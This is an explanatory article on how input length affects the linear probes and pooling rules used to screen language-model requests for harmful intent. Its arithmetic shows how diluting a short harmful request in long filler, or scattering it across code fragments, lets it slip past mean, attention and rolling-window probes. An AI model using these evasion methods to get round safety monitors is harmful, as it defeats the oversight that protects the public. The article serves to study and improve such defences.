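# How input length affects linear probes and single-direction detectors of harmful intent

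## How a probe turns an input of any length into one score

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on the numbers a neural network computes internally. Companies that offer large language models to the public have begun to use probes to screen requests for harmful intent, such as wanting to build a weapon or break into a computer network. The language model already computes these numbers while it processes a request, so the probe only has to multiply each one by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the total is high enough, the company's system can refuse the request or send it on for a slower, more careful check.

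Developers usually fit these probes on short prompts, but the models now accept inputs as long as several novels. On inputs that long, some probes that work well on a paragraph miss nearly every attack or flag a lot of harmless traffic. These failures come mostly from the steps that turn the text into a final score.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, has 24 layers and 896 numbers per token; large models have several times as many of both. A token's *activation* at a given layer is the vector that the model computes for it at that layer.

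Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so each token carries a running total through the layers. Researchers call this total the *residual stream*. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a group that studies the insides of neural networks, credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Researchers usually probe the residual stream because a single vector there holds the sum of what all the earlier layers have added.

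In the models discussed here, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's activation can therefore reflect the whole prompt, whereas a harmful request has no effect on the activations of tokens that precede it.

### Fitting the weights

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these classifiers, which did not influence the networks, to thermometers.

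To build a probe for harmful intent, a developer collects prompts labelled "harmful" or "harmless", runs each one through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. This can take very little data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used 100 harmful instructions from the public collection AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from another, Alpaca, plus 50 more of each to choose the layer. The AdvBench prompts all ended in a full stop and the Alpaca prompts almost never did, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark could tell the groups apart almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. A probe will use whatever separates its two groups of examples, so it could also learn a systematic difference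 in length.

There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the probe's output is close to 1 on the harmful examples and close to 0 on the harmless ones, with a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, minimised a loss of this kind on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a layer they had picked by cross-validation. The other way needs no iteration at all. The developer averages the activations of the harmful prompts (call the average m₁), averages those of the harmless prompts (m₀), and takes the difference, scaled to length one:

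w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Such a vector is a *direction* in the space of activations. A *single-direction detector* scores an activation by its projection onto that direction, which is how far along the direction the activation lies. The weights learned by logistic regression also form a direction, so both kinds of detector do the same arithmetic at run time and differ in how the developer obtained the vector.

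The labels apply to texts, not to the people who write them. A security consultant with a contract and an intruder without one may type the same words, in which case the model computes the same activations and the probe returns the same score. The probe can detect a person's purpose only where the wording reveals it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose attacks on computer systems as their test domain partly because harmful requests there look so much like valuable defensive ones. Wording can also mislead a probe. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe detects high-stakes conversations rather than harmful intent as such, wrote about a hundred tricky test prompts by hand. The probe flagged a question from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to fetch a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".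 Jokes could lower the score of a high-stakes prompt, and so could ethical vocabulary, as in a plea for "responsible money laundering".

### One score per token, one score per input

For a single token with activation x, the score is

s = w·x + b

where w·x is the weighted sum of the entries of x, and b is a constant that shifts all scores up or down. With only two entries, w = (2, −1), x = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Many probes then pass the score through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1; here it gives about 0.82.

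An input of n tokens has n activations, and the probe gives each one a score. The *pooling* rule reduces these n scores to a single score for the whole input. Length affects the probe most directly here, because pooling is the only step that depends on the number of tokens.

Suppose a probe gives the six tokens of a request the scores −2, −1, −2, 4, 3 and 1. *Last-token reading* returns the final score, 1. It relies on the model to carry the relevant information forward to the last token. To help with this, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append a question that asks the model whether the input contains harmful biological information, then read the activation at the end of the question. *Mean pooling* returns the average of all the scores, 0.5. *Max pooling* returns the highest score, 4.

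The remaining rules fall between the average and the maximum. A *moving-average probe* smooths the scores by mixing each one with the values before it, and returns the highest smoothed value (about 2.1 here, if old and new count equally). An *attention probe* averages the scores using learned weights computed from the activations, so some tokens count far more than others. A *rolling-window probe* averages the scores within short runs of adjacent tokens and returns the highest average, which is 3.5 here for runs of two tokens. With a threshold of 3, max pooling and rolling windows flag the same six scores that last-token reading, mean pooling and the moving average do not.

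The literature uses "max pooling" for two different operations. In the sense above, the probe scores every token and keeps the highest score. Llorente-Saguer and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) instead take the maximum of each entry of the activation across all tokens and score the resulting vector. The two operations can give very different scores. If the probe's weights are (1, 1), tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) each score 3, so the highest token score is 3. The entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which matches neither token's activation and scores 6. Averaging the activations and then scoring them gives the same number as averaging the token scores, as long as no sigmoid is applied to those scores before averaging.

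Many developers fit a probe with one pooling rule and score with another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, fit their moving-average probe with mean pooling and apply the moving average only afterwards. This is convenient but can make the probe less accurate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used directions fitted at the last token to score every token with max pooling. This did worse than last-token reading in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 on AUROC, a measure explained below on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fitted direction also depends on how activations are read. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that directions fitted to the last token and to the entry-by-entry maximum lay about 73 degrees apart at the same layer, although each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other kind of reading.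 Llorente-Saguer reasonably concludes that fitting a probe finds a direction that works for one way of extracting activations, rather than the feature the model itself uses to recognise harm.

No single pooling rule works best in every case, even on short texts. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compared pooling rules on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Reading the last token worked best for the environmental sentences, while taking the maximum worked best for the social and governance sentences.

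### Thresholds and errors

The system flags an input when its score is above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold produces more *false positives*, harmless inputs that the system flags, and raising it produces more *false negatives*, harmful inputs that the system misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that it catches, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

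Real attacks are rare, so developers set thresholds with more concern for false positives than for missed attacks. If a million requests contain 100 harmful ones, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches every attack, about 99% of its flags are mistaken. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds at which their classifiers refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

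Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be of little use. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless inputs and 100 harmful ones. Of the harmless inputs, 980 are everyday questions that score near 0, and 20 are questions from security students that all score 0.90. Of the harmful inputs, 30 score 0.95 and 70 score 0.80. The 30 score higher than every harmless input, and the 70 score higher than 98% of them, so AUROC is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.986. If the detector may flag at most 1% of the harmless inputs, which is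 ten, the threshold must be above 0.90 to avoid flagging all 20 student questions. At that threshold, the detector catches 30 of the 100 harmful inputs.

The numbers above are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. On Llorente-Saguer's test prompts, ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, reached an AUROC of 0.94 but caught 30% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives. This second figure, the *true positive rate at 1% false positives*, is more informative than AUROC for a detector that has to run on live traffic.

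A figure at one point of the curve is noisy, however, because a handful of harmless inputs can decide it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use *log-space AUROC*, the area under the curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis, which they run from 0.1% to 10%. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%, and everything above 10% drops out. Scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, the invented detector falls from 0.986 to about 0.54. (Chance on this scale is about 0.02, so log-space values and ordinary AUROC values do not compare.)

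No form of AUROC shows whether a threshold chosen on short inputs still works on long ones. If scores rise with length but harmful and harmless inputs of the same length keep their order, AUROC at that length stays the same while a fixed threshold flags more harmless text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports an example with a detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents. The detector scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score. AUROC was still 0.998 on documents of 2,000 words, but the false positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose with length.

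### Why developers use probes, and why length matters now

The main argument for probes is that they need much less computation than the alternative, a second language model that reads every request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe needs only the activations that the main model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per token in each layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report savings of six orders of magnitude against language-model monitors of comparable accuracy. These comparisons leave out the work of computing the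 activations, which is appropriate only for someone who is already running the model. Appending a question to the input also reduces the saving, since the model has to process the extra tokens; Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use illustrative figures of 3% of the model's running cost for that design and 0.1% for a plain probe.

Probes take little compute, but they aren't accurate enough to act alone. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they tried caught 55%. Many developers therefore put the probe first in a *cascade*, where it decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a classifier that uses more compute. A false alarm from the probe then uses some extra compute, but the user never notices.

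Google has deployed probes against cyber attacks in Gemini, whose inputs can run to 1,040,000 tokens. The short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues collected for these probes all have fewer than 10,000 tokens. Long prompts take a lot of storage, which is one reason to fit probes on short ones. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the activations of a million-token prompt at a single layer fill about 8 gigabytes. But an attacker can paste a 50-token request (the *harmful span*) into a million tokens of ordinary code (the *filler*), which makes the harmful span one part in 20,000 of what the pooling rule has to summarise.

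## What the arithmetic of pooling predicts as inputs grow

As an input grows, a pooling rule can fail because the filler outweighs the harmful span, or because there are so many filler tokens that some eventually score high by chance. An invented example shows which rules fail in which way. A 50-token harmful request sits inside harmless filler. Each harmful token scores +4, and the filler tokens score −1 on average, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The system flags an input whose pooled score is above 0. The example assumes that input length doesn't affect a token's score, but in a real model the activations may also shift as the context grows.

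### Mean pooling

An attack of n tokens contains 50 tokens at +4 and n − 50 at about −1, so its average score is

(50 × 4 − (n − 50)) / n = (250 − n) / n

The average is +1.5 at 100 tokens, 0 at 250 and −0.75 at 1,000. At one million it is −0.99975, almost the same as the average for pure filler. Noise moves the average by only about 0.03 at 250 tokens, so the probe goes from catching nearly every such attack at 235 tokens to catching almost none at 265.

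More generally, if k harmful tokens score h, the filler averages μ and the threshold is τ, the probe catches attacks shorter than

n = k (h − μ) / (τ − μ)

Doubling the length of the request doubles this limit. The limit also depends on the filler's score. If the attacker hides the request in network-security code that scores −0.1 on average, the limit rises from 250 tokens to 2,050.

In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that varied content damages text embeddings more than length does. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a text for search. They prove that if k sentence embeddings, scaled to unit vectors, have an average pairwise cosine distance of C, their average cosine distance from the pooled vector is 1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k). For C = 0.5 this is 0.13 with two sentences, 0.26 with ten and never more than 0.29, so adding sentences soon makes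 little difference if C stays the same. In a test on real embeddings of ten-sentence texts, the average distance between sentences and their average distance from the pooled vector rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

However, the theorem describes the average sentence, and a detector has to find an unusual one. If 99 sentences have identical vectors and one has a vector at right angles to them, the average distance from the pooled vector is about 0.01, but the odd sentence's distance is 0.99. Uniform filler can therefore hide a harmful request very well.

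A developer could lower the threshold for long inputs, but this helps less as n grows. The request raises the average by 250/n, while the noise in the average shrinks more slowly, as 0.5/√n. At 10,000 tokens the rise is still five standard deviations, so AUROC is above 0.999 even though a threshold of 0 misses every attack. At one million tokens the rise is half a standard deviation and AUROC falls to about 0.64. These figures optimistically assume that all filler has the same average. If averages differ between documents with a standard deviation of 0.1, AUROC is below 0.6 at 10,000 tokens.

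### Attention pooling

An attention probe computes two numbers for each token: a value, which plays the part of the token's score, and an attention score, which sets its weight. The *softmax* function raises e to the power of each attention score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the harmful tokens' attention scores exceed the filler's by Δ. Their combined share of the weight is

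c = 50e^Δ / (50e^Δ + n − 50)

and the probe returns 4c − (1 − c) = 5c − 1. The harmful tokens therefore need more than a fifth of the weight, which requires

Δ > ln( (n − 50)/50 × 0.2/0.8 )

At 250 tokens the required advantage is 0, because equal weights give the same result as mean pooling. It rises to about 1.6 at 1,000 tokens and 8.5 at one million, growing by 2.3 with every tenfold increase in length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves the general form of this inequality for attention inside language models, which uses the same softmax. If the filler's attention scores vary with a standard deviation of 2, a few high-scoring filler tokens get much of the weight, and the required advantage over the average filler token grows by another 2.

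Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward so large an advantage. With Δ = 5, the harmful tokens hold 89% of the weight at 1,000 tokens and the probe returns 3.4 out of 4. Further training on prompts of that length could hardly improve the score, yet the same probe misses the request beyond about 30,000 tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. This guarantees failure at some length, but if the bounds are wide enough, that length could exceed the model's maximum input.

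In harmless text, the attention average settles near a fixed value as the input grows, about −0.75 if attention scores rise one for one with token scores. The arithmetic therefore predicts missed attacks rather than false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but the long-input errors they report for their plain attention probe are missed attacks.

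Other weighting rules reduce the score advantage that harmful tokens need. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with log n, which matches the growth in the required advantage. Vasylenko and colleagues use α-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. With α = 1.5 and no noise, 50 harmful tokens need an advantage of only 0.28 at any length. With noise, they must also outscore the highest-scoring filler token, which among a million normally distributed scores is almost five standard deviations above the average. Both papers apply these rules to attention inside the language model, so their benefit to a probe is a conjecture.

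### Running an attention probe token by token

Each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones, so an attention probe might seem to need the whole input again at every step. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers for each attention head (each separate set of weights). One is the current average A, and the other is the total Z of the exponentiated attention scores so far. When a token arrives with attention score a and value v, the probe computes

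β = e^a / (Z + e^a)

then replaces A with A + β(v − A) and Z with Z + e^a. It can then discard the token's activation. In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, since Z itself could become too large for the computer to represent. Computation grows in proportion to length and memory stays constant. The method works because the probe uses the same learned vector to compute every attention score; it does not extend to probes that stack several layers of attention.

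A system can also check the running score after every token. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines such a monitor, which raises an alarm the first time its signal crosses a fixed threshold. The position of the request then matters. With Δ = 5, a request at the start of the input brings the running score to 4 after 50 tokens, and the system flags it before filler can dilute the score. If a million filler tokens come first, the score never rises above −0.96.

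### Max pooling

Max pooling does not dilute the request, because the highest score is at least 4 whatever text surrounds the request. However, about 2.3% of filler tokens score above 0, so the developer has to raise the threshold above 0, which would flag 90% of harmless inputs of just 100 tokens.

If each filler token has a probability p of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of n tokens crosses is

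1 − (1 − p)^n

For a detector to flag 1% of harmless 100-token inputs, each harmless token's chance p of crossing the threshold must be about 1 in 10,000, which puts the threshold at about 0.86. A harmless million-token input then has about 100 crossings, and one is enough to flag it. The count would be the same if the scores didn't follow a bell curve, as long as the tokens are independent and the threshold still flags 1% of harmless 100-token inputs.

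Whether a higher threshold can solve the problem depends on the shape of the noise. With Gaussian noise, a threshold of 1.81 brings false alarms back to 1% at one million tokens and is still far below the harmful tokens' score of 4. If the noise has the same standard deviation but heavier, exponential tails (a Laplace distribution), keeping false alarms at 1% requires a threshold of 2.0 at 100 tokens and 5.3 at one million. The detector then misses the attack at one million tokens because the threshold is above the harmful tokens' score.

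Real activations can have very heavy tails. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions that an algorithm learns without labels and of which only a few should be active on any token. Some of these features respond orders of magnitude more strongly to the marker at the start of a text than to ordinary tokens. A developer would notice that outlier on short prompts, because they also contain the marker, but could miss one caused by a rare word or strange formatting that might appear only once in a million tokens.

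Neighbouring tokens in real text also tend to have similar scores. Under max pooling, threshold crossings therefore cluster, so the system flags somewhat fewer long inputs than the formula predicts. This similarity makes false alarms much more common under rules that average nearby tokens.

### Moving averages

The moving average that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use gives half the weight to the newest token:

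m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1)

The probe returns the highest value of the running average m. A single token contributes half its score, and four equal scores in a row move the average 94% of the way to that score. After filler that scores −1, one harmful token raises the average to 1.5, and four in a row raise it to about 3.7. The rule therefore detects the request however long the input is, as max pooling does.

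It also shares the weakness of max pooling. Its short memory reduces the standard deviation of the noise only from 0.5 to 0.29, about as much as averaging three tokens would. With the threshold at 0, the score of a harmless million-token input crosses it roughly 270 times.

How much a single outlier can raise the average depends on whether the scores pass through a sigmoid before smoothing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply the sigmoid to each token score first, while Kramár and colleagues smooth the raw scores. The sigmoid caps each token at 1, so a single token can lift the average from its usual filler level of 0.27 to at most 0.63. With raw scores, one token at +40 lifts it from −1 to 19.5. Both versions start the average at 0, which means "certainly harmless" after the sigmoid but is exactly the example's threshold for raw scores. In the raw version, the first filler token therefore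 has a 2.3% chance of causing a false alarm, compared with about 0.03% for a later one.

### Rolling windows

A rolling-window probe with a window of ten returns the highest value of

(s_(t−9) + … + s_t) / 10

A window entirely inside the harmful request averages 4, regardless of input length. Windows of filler average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a filler window reaches 0 only if its average is more than six standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is about 1.3 in ten billion per window. An input of a million tokens has almost a million windows, so the system flags about one in 8,000 harmless inputs of that length.

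This result depends heavily on the scores being independent. If every pair of scores in the same window has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the window's average rises to 0.22, and the expected number of false crossings in a million tokens rises from 0.00013 to about 2. Heavy tails have a similar effect, since one token at +9 is enough to bring a window of otherwise average filler up to the threshold.

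Longer windows smooth out more noise but need more harmful tokens to trigger the probe. In the example, harmful tokens must fill over a fifth of the window, which means at least three in a window of ten and nine in the 40-token window that McKenzie and colleagues use. An attacker can exploit this by spreading the request out. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful question among functions scattered through a codebase and ask the model to put it back together. If each window of ten contains only one harmful token, its average is −0.5 and the probe misses the request. Max pooling would catch it if the fragments still scored +4, but a fragment may look harmless until the model reassembles the question.

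Kramár and colleagues' probe takes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and returns the highest average, so a harmful token shares attention weight with nine other tokens instead of a million.

Requiring several consecutive tokens above the threshold also suppresses isolated high scores. In the example, five consecutive scores above 0 would occur by chance about 0.006 times in a million filler tokens. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) applies this rule to alarms for failures in a model's output, with runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens. Longer runs allowed a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate, so more tokens crossed it. But the first alarm came no earlier, because the system had to wait for the run to finish. Correlated scores weaken this rule too by making long accidental runs more likely.

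### Detectors built on a few sparse features

Some detectors replace the single direction with a few sparse-autoencoder features and keep each feature's highest activation over the text. If a feature fires on one in every 100,000 harmless tokens, it fires at least once in 0.1% of 100-token inputs, 63% of 100,000-token inputs and more than 99.99% of million-token inputs.

Requiring several features to fire does not prevent this, because the detector takes each feature's maximum separately, so the features can fire in unrelated places. If a detector requires five such features, all independent, the chance that all five fire somewhere in a harmless input is about one in a million billion at 100 tokens and over 99.9% at one million tokens.

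*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) argues for max pooling in a detector of answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. The paper proves that the information in a feature's maximum grows in proportion to length, as long as the feature is expected to fire far less than once in the whole text. If a feature fires on 2 tokens in 100,000 in bad answers and 1 in 100,000 in good ones, the chance that it fires at least once is 2% in bad answers and 1% in good ones at 1,000 tokens, and 86% and 63% at 100,000 tokens. At one million tokens it is almost certain to fire in both, so whether it fires no longer helps to tell them apart.

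The proof also assumes that every token of a bad answer has the higher firing rate, so longer answers provide more evidence. A request pasted into filler has only 50 such tokens, so more filler adds many chances of a mistaken firing but no evidence of harm.

Averaging the features would bring back dilution. Some features are also too common to help under either pooling rule. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports a feature, supposedly about climate change, that is active on over 96% of tokens.

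### Very short inputs

Averages are also unreliable on very short inputs, because a single word can shift the mean a lot. In the harmless four-token command "kill the background process", a score of +4 on "kill" and −1 on each of the other tokens gives a mean of +0.25, and the system flags it. In 1,000 tokens of filler, the same word raises the mean by only 0.005. A monitor that checks a running average after every token has this problem at the start of every input, even a long one.

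A prompt can also be shorter than the rolling window, leaving no full window to score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average over 16 tokens during training and, for shorter texts, average whatever tokens are available, which is mean pooling. Counting the missing tokens as zeros would instead pull the score towards 0. For example, five tokens at +4 in a window of ten would average 2 instead of 4.

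### One threshold, many lengths

The table follows the example from 100 tokens to one million. The max-pooling column uses the threshold of 0.86, and the others use 0.

| Input length (tokens) | Mean score of an attack | Attention advantage needed | Harmless inputs flagged, max pooling | Harmless inputs flagged, windows of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | none | 1% | 1 in 90 million |
| 1,000 | −0.75 | 1.6 | 10% | 1 in 8 million |
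| 10,000 | −0.975 | 3.9 | 63% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 100,000 | −0.9975 | 6.2 | over 99.9% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.99975 | 8.5 | virtually all | 1 in 8,000 |

As inputs grow, a mean-pooling probe needs a lower threshold to keep working, and a max-pooling probe needs a higher one. A threshold is therefore valid only for the input lengths on which the developer set it. Tests near one million tokens have found many missed attacks and many false alarms.

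Setting the threshold on real traffic of mixed lengths does not solve this if most of the traffic is short. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmless inputs have 100 tokens and one has a million. With max pooling and a threshold of 0.86, the overall false positive rate is 1.1%, barely above the 1% target, even though the system flags nearly every long harmless input.

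## What experiments on short prompts show, and what they cannot show

Prompts of one or two sentences barely test the pooling rule, but they can show what a probe's score responds to. If the score tracks dangerous-sounding words rather than harmful requests, ordinary filler will sometimes score high, and long harmless inputs will cause many more false alarms than short ones.

### A direction that works across test sets

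Llorente-Saguer reports the strongest positive result. The study covers 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families. Each family includes a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and an "abliterated" version whose weights were edited so that it no longer refuses. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC never fell below 0.970. It differed by at most 0.003 between the abliterated and instruction-tuned models, so the probe doesn't simply detect that the model is about to refuse.

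Three of the test sets were not used in the fitting. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply harmful requests, and XSTest supplies 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. With harmless prompts from Alpaca, average AUROC was 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench. With harmless prompts from XSTest, it rose to 0.979 and 0.975. This is odd, because harmless prompts with alarming wording should be harder to distinguish from harmful requests.

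At a 1% false positive rate, ShieldGemma detected 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest, which brought its overall detection rate down to 30%. Other dedicated classifiers did far better, with Llama Guard 3 detecting 93% and WildGuard 99.6%, both more than the probe. All of these figures are imprecise because 1% of the 750 harmless test prompts is only seven or eight prompts. For one model, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's detection rate runs from 46% to 84%.

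The main results use the entry-by-entry maximum, so they don't depend on any single token. In a separate test on the four instruction-following models, Llorente-Saguer wrapped each prompt in the model's chat format and read the last token. This worked better, with an AUROC of 0.993 and 91% detection.

The paper doesn't report prompt lengths, though every prompt is a single instruction or question. It also has no baseline that scores prompts by length alone, which would be useful because the maximum of an entry can rise but not fall as a prompt gets longer. Even a random direction reached an average AUROC of 0.64 after its sign was set to give a value above 0.5. Length could explain part of that result, but so could any other difference between the collections.

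### Words and phrasing

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) applied nearly the same method to five larger models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It also included a control that uses no language model. The control counts the words and word pairs in each prompt, gives more weight to rare ones, and fits a logistic regression to the same 200 AdvBench and Alpaca prompts as the probes.

On a test of separating unseen AdvBench prompts from XSTest prompts, the word counter reached an AUROC of 0.976, a counter of short character strings reached 0.987, and the probes reached 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts. At those thresholds, the word counter flagged 12 of the 250 XSTest prompts, the character counter flagged 2, and each probe flagged at most 3. A low false positive rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe responds to the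 meaning of a request. Phrasing may explain much of the result, because AdvBench prompts are commands and most XSTest prompts are questions. It would also explain why Llorente-Saguer's probe performed better on XSTest than on Alpaca, which consists largely of commands.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the effect of phrasing directly. They fitted support vector machines, another standard kind of classifier, to the last token's activation at the final layer of seven models. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. A simple classifier based on word counts came close, at 84% to 100%.

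The probes did much worse on collections they had not been trained on. Probes trained to tell Alpaca prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, caught at most 15% of AdvBench prompts and at most 7.5% of HarmBench prompts. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe caught no HarmBench prompts but flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in another collection, Dolly.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless rewrites. In a follow-up on AdvBench and HarmBench, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, and the false positive rate fell from 64–79% to 0–17%.

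These probes clearly relied on phrasing. But the harmful and harmless examples in their training data came from collections with different styles, so a probe could easily separate them by style alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm.

Wang and colleagues also found false positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest, where Schwarz found at most 1.2%. The two studies differ in training data, layer, pooling and threshold, and each figure describes a particular probe rather than probes in general.

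### Removing the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper, makes the stronger claim that linear probes are "sophisticated keyword counters". Removing highly predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models.

An AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking has reversed, with a random harmless prompt outscoring a random harmful one more than 90% of the time. Multiplying every score by −1 would give an AUROC above 0.90. If a keyword counter found no keywords in either group, it would give every prompt the same score, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5, the chance level. So either some predictive words remained, or something else in the prompts still separated the groups.

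The ablation itself may have created that difference. Suppose a probe adds 5 points for each dangerous word and 0.1 for each token. A 12-token harmful prompt with two dangerous words scores 11.2, and a 12-token harmless prompt scores 1.2. Deleting the two words leaves a 10-token prompt that scores 1.0. If all prompts are like these, AUROC falls from 1 to 0 because of a two-token difference in length. Replacing the words with neutral ones, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

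Deleting the predictive words from a prompt can also remove its harmful meaning. "How do I build a" is not a dangerous request, so a perfect detector of harmful requests should give it a low score. The ablation supports only the claim that the probes' accuracy depended on those words, which would also be true of a probe that used their meaning in context.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports smaller losses from a similar procedure, but its probes target sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias rather than harmful intent. Filtering out the text that reveals the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

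A better test of keyword reliance is to keep the vocabulary the same and change the intent. Standard probes also showed weaknesses on prompts of this kind in *The Illusion of Intent*. In a preliminary pilot, training on pairs of such prompts made the probes considerably more robust.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz's main experiment uses 70 matched pairs of requests. Each pair has one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. A language model drafted the requests, each 20 to 38 words long, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

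The probes and thresholds stayed exactly as they were after fitting on AdvBench and Alpaca:

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched requests | Pairs in the right order (of 70) | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
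| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The probes usually gave the harmful request the higher score within a pair, yet they flagged most of the harmless requests. This can happen when the topic affects the score more than whether the request is harmful. Suppose a harmful malware request scores 9 and a harmless one scores 8, while a harmful lock-picking request scores 6 and a harmless one scores 5. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly. A threshold of 5.5 flags the harmless malware request, and a threshold of 8.5 misses the harmful lock-picking request.

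The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped. On Llama 3.1 8B, 14 of the 70 harmless requests scored above the median harmful request, and 17 harmful requests scored below the median harmless one. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the counts were only 2 and 4. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the false positive and false negative rates was still 23% to 33%, where guessing would give 50%.

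Length may have contributed to the false alarms at the original thresholds. The matched requests are longer than most AdvBench and XSTest prompts, and the probes use the entry-by-entry maximum, so extra tokens could shift every score. Such a shift would affect both members of a pair, so it can't easily explain the errors that remained after Schwarz reset the thresholds.

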